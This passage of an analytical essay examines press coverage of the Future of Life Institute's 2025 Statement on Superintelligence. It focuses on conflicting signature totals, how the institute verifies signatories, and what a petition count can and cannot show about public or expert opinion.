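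The press reported the two conditions less accurately. Among the headlines, only CBS's hints at them, with the words "for now", and some reporters changed the demand in the body of their stories. Bloomberg wrote that the ban would last until superintelligence could be "deployed safely", although the Statement calls for prohibiting its development. Dastin wrote that the ban would last until the public "demands" the technology, which is a stronger condition than buy-in. Semafor described a ban on research that *could lead to* superintelligence, which is much broader than the Statement's wording and close to what Dean Ball feared the Statement would mean in practice.

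The poll got less attention than the famous signatories. FLI put it in the headline of its release, but none of the fifteen news headlines mentions it, and the Associated Press, AFP and Reuters stories leave out its results. This was a loss for FLI, because those agencies supply newspapers and websites around the world. FLI wanted people to know how many others shared their view, and a survey of 2,000 adults is better evidence of that than a list of celebrities. But a reader who saw only the names "Prince Harry and Steve Bannon" would still learn that opposition to superintelligence crossed political lines.

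### The hype objection

O'Brien asked whether worries about superintelligence also feed the hype around AI. He wrote that companies trying to build superintelligence sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes the products easier to sell and has added to concern about a financial bubble. As a recent example, he cited an OpenAI researcher whom mathematicians had ridiculed for claiming that ChatGPT had solved open problems when it had found existing solutions online.

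Tegmark agreed that "a ton of stuff" was overhyped and that investors should be careful, but said AI had still advanced faster over the previous four years than most people had predicted. That answers the claim that the danger is imaginary, but not the claim that such warnings help AI companies by making their products sound powerful. FLI could have answered the second claim better by pointing to the Statement itself. A company hoping to sell superintelligence gains little from a campaign to make developing it illegal, even if a warning about extinction might flatter the company.

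### After the first day

FLI kept promoting the Statement after the first stories came out. On the evening of 22 October, it posted on X about a Fox segment in which a speaker called "controllable" the key word in the text. FLI later listed coverage by CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter sent to more than 60,000 subscribers, and asked readers to sign and share the Statement.

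In its newsletter, FLI also recommended a video by Siliconversations, whom it called "our friends". The video's maker said it might be their most important and, unlike most of the news stories, directly asked viewers to sign the statement. Mowshowitz reported that Ball had offered to continue his argument with Tegmark live. The two debated the following month.

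## Counting and checking the signatures

Journalists who covered the launch reported from 700 to 2,000 signers, and FLI announced more than 15,000 the same evening. The figures differ mainly because FLI collected signatures in two stages. It first gathered the advance signatories, whom Hardin called "initial signatories" in the press release, and then let anyone sign on the Statement's website.

TIME and AFP counted over 700 people, and NBC counted over 800. Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, a republished story, gives over 850. These are probably all counts of advance signatories, made at slightly different times as late names came in. The public had probably begun to sign by the time Gizmodo counted 1,300 "and counting" and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000.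 Gizmodo still described its 1,300 as public figures, which was probably wrong for many of them. Semafor still wrote of "hundreds of public figures" that evening, which is compatible with FLI's 15,000 because Semafor meant well-known people and FLI meant everyone who had signed.

The total kept rising quickly. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported more than 29,000 signatures, apparently within days. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his essay, part of which a blog reposted on 27 October. FLI gave almost 65,000 in its October newsletter, which it rounded up to "over 65,000" in the headline. Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, provides a rough outside check on that figure. *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween*, a market on the total at the end of 31 October, ended with a result between 30,000 and 99,999.

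A month later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), the total was above 120,000.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | over 700 | TIME, AFP |
| 22 October | over 800 | NBC |
| 22 October or soon after | over 850 | Ammon News |
| 22 October or soon after | over 1,300 | Gizmodo |
| 22 October or soon after | over 2,000 | The Daily Beast |
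| 22 October, evening | over 15,000 | Future of Life Institute, post on X |
| Within days | over 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| By 27 October | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| Late October | over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| About 31 October | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute, October newsletter |
| About 30 November | over 120,000 | Future of Life Institute, November newsletter |
| 12 February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
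| 17 June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, the Statement's website |
| 6 December 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |

### 134,015 or 71,390

The figures in the last four rows come from two websites, both run by FLI. The latest figure from the Statement's own website, 71,390, is just over half of the 134,015 on FLI's main site.

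FLI had probably stopped updating its list by February, because a live counter would be unlikely to stay at exactly 134,015 from then until December. The number is unlikely to be a typo, though, because it is about what one would expect a month or two after FLI announced 120,000 signatures. The figure on the Statement's website is stranger, because it is only about 6,400 higher than the total FLI gave at the end of October. Either the count passed 120,000 and FLI later removed tens of thousands of signatures, or the two websites' totals measure different things.

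FLI has given no known explanation for the difference, on either website or elsewhere. It may have removed duplicates and fakes. The pause letter may be a precedent, since Gizmodo reported more than 33,000 signatures for it and FLI's list has 31,810. But that is a drop of about 4%, and a clean-up of the Statement would have had to remove nearly half the names. Alternatively, the higher number may include everyone who filled in the form, and the lower one only those who then confirmed their email address.

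The third candidate is Ekō, a campaigning organization that ran the same petition on its own site. FLI's total of 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō, a round number that looks more like an estimate or a fixed allowance than a running count. If FLI had once included many more, removing them would have lowered the total. To account for the whole gap, Ekō would have had to supply more than 60,000 signatures that FLI no longer counts. Ekō can collect that many, since *The Human Statement*, its later appeal for human control of AI, had 340,000 by September 2026. But FLI did not say in November how many of its 120,000 signatures came from Ekō.

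There is too little evidence to prefer any one of these explanations, and more than one could be true. Until FLI explains the difference, "more than 70,000" is the safest description of the total, because both websites support it.

### How FLI checks names

On the signatories' page of an older letter, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), FLI says that every signature it publishes goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its "data vetting team". Some names also get a "verified" mark, which means that FLI has either been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration online that the person signed.

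The same wording appears on FLI's page for its letter on research priorities in AI, so it looks like a general policy. FLI probably treats the Statement's signatures the same way, but the Statement has a separate website, and the page with its text and signature counter does not describe any checks.

These checks catch different problems. Email verification proves that somebody controls an address, but a prankster can open an account in a famous person's name. A duplicate filter stops the same address from signing twice but may miss a person who has two addresses. Only the steps behind the "verified" mark connect a name to the person. Staff could not realistically take those steps for everyone. Even at one minute each, checking 71,390 names would take about 1,200 hours, or some 30 weeks of full-time work for one employee.

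FLI learned from its 2023 pause letter that weak checks let in false signatures. It opened the letter to the public without properly verifying who was signing, and the list soon included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, neither of whom had signed. LeCun publicly denied signing and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. FLI removed false names and kept collecting signatures, but it stopped displaying new ones while its staff caught up with the checking. It also told readers that it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

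A few hundred made-up names that nobody recognized would have made little difference to a list of 30,000, but one fake celebrity signature gave critics a reason to doubt the real ones when press attention was highest. The two-stage launch in 2025 reduced this risk because Tegmark had spoken to many of the initial signatories himself, and FLI could confirm the names reporters would care about before opening the form to the public.

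Stricter checks have drawbacks too. The Center for AI Safety required people to confirm a work email address before it accepted their signatures on its own 2023 statement. Some genuine signers overlooked the confirmation message until the organizers made it more noticeable, and staff still had to investigate submissions from addresses they could not match to a person.

Ekō's version of the petition may have involved less checking. On launch day a forum user called plex posted links to both versions and guessed, with a question mark, that Ekō's had less checking and more privacy. The next day another user encouraged people to share the petition widely and gave a separate link for anyone who wanted their name to be public. Ekō's form for the Statement is no longer easy to find, but its form for the Pro-Human Declaration, at Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, has fields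 for an email address, a full name and a country. It has none for a job or an employer, which a checker would need to distinguish people with the same name.

Signing anonymously appeals to AI company employees who fear the consequences of signing publicly. It does less to create the common knowledge FLI wants, because the signature adds to the total but the signer's colleagues still don't know that one of them agrees.

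### What a signature count measures

At least 70,000 signatures, if most are genuine, show that many people were willing to put their names to a prohibition. That is an achievement for a campaign whose organizers thought people were afraid to say what they believed. But the total counts every signature equally, however much or little the signer risked. Leo Gao signed as an employee of OpenAI, while somebody else may have filled in the form in a minute after watching a video.

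The count is a poor measure of public opinion because people chose whether to take part and the form had no option to oppose the statement. It depends heavily on how many people the organizers can reach through FLI's newsletter and Ekō's supporters. On the Human Statement page, Ekō also gives each signer a personal invitation to pass on to friends.

FLI's poll is a better guide to US public opinion than the signature count. The 64% of US adults who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions would be roughly 170 million people. Either of FLI's signature totals, which include signers from all over the world, is less than 0.1% of that. The gap doesn't count against the poll, since most Americans presumably never saw the form, but it means that even a doubling of the signatures would be little evidence of a change in US opinion.

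The Center for AI Safety drew a stronger conclusion in its newsletter, writing that the breadth of the signers "demonstrates that opinions are changing" and that FLI's poll confirmed it. Showing change requires at least two measurements of the same thing, and the poll was a single survey. The obvious earlier measurement is the pause letter, with its 31,810 signatures, but it had a different text and its count included no total from Ekō. The difference in text matters because someone could sign only the Statement without having changed their mind. Mowshowitz, for example, refused to sign the pause letter and still thinks it did harm, but he signed the Statement because he read it as a much narrower request.

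The total also doesn't show what experts think. FLI counted five Nobel laureates among the signers at the launch and eight by the end of October, alongside researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These signatures are notable, but nobody knows how many laureates and researchers saw the Statement and decided not to sign. Surveying a defined group of AI researchers on the same question would be far more informative. The survey could also cover whether superintelligence can be built safely, which is the subject of the Statement's first condition but not something signers had to answer.

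Politicians may notice a large petition, especially if their own voters have signed it. But FLI's headline figure is a worldwide total, so a member of Congress can't tell from it how many signers live in their district. The AI companies ignored the pause letter, and there is little reason to expect them to behave differently because this statement has two or four times as many signatures, depending on which website is right.
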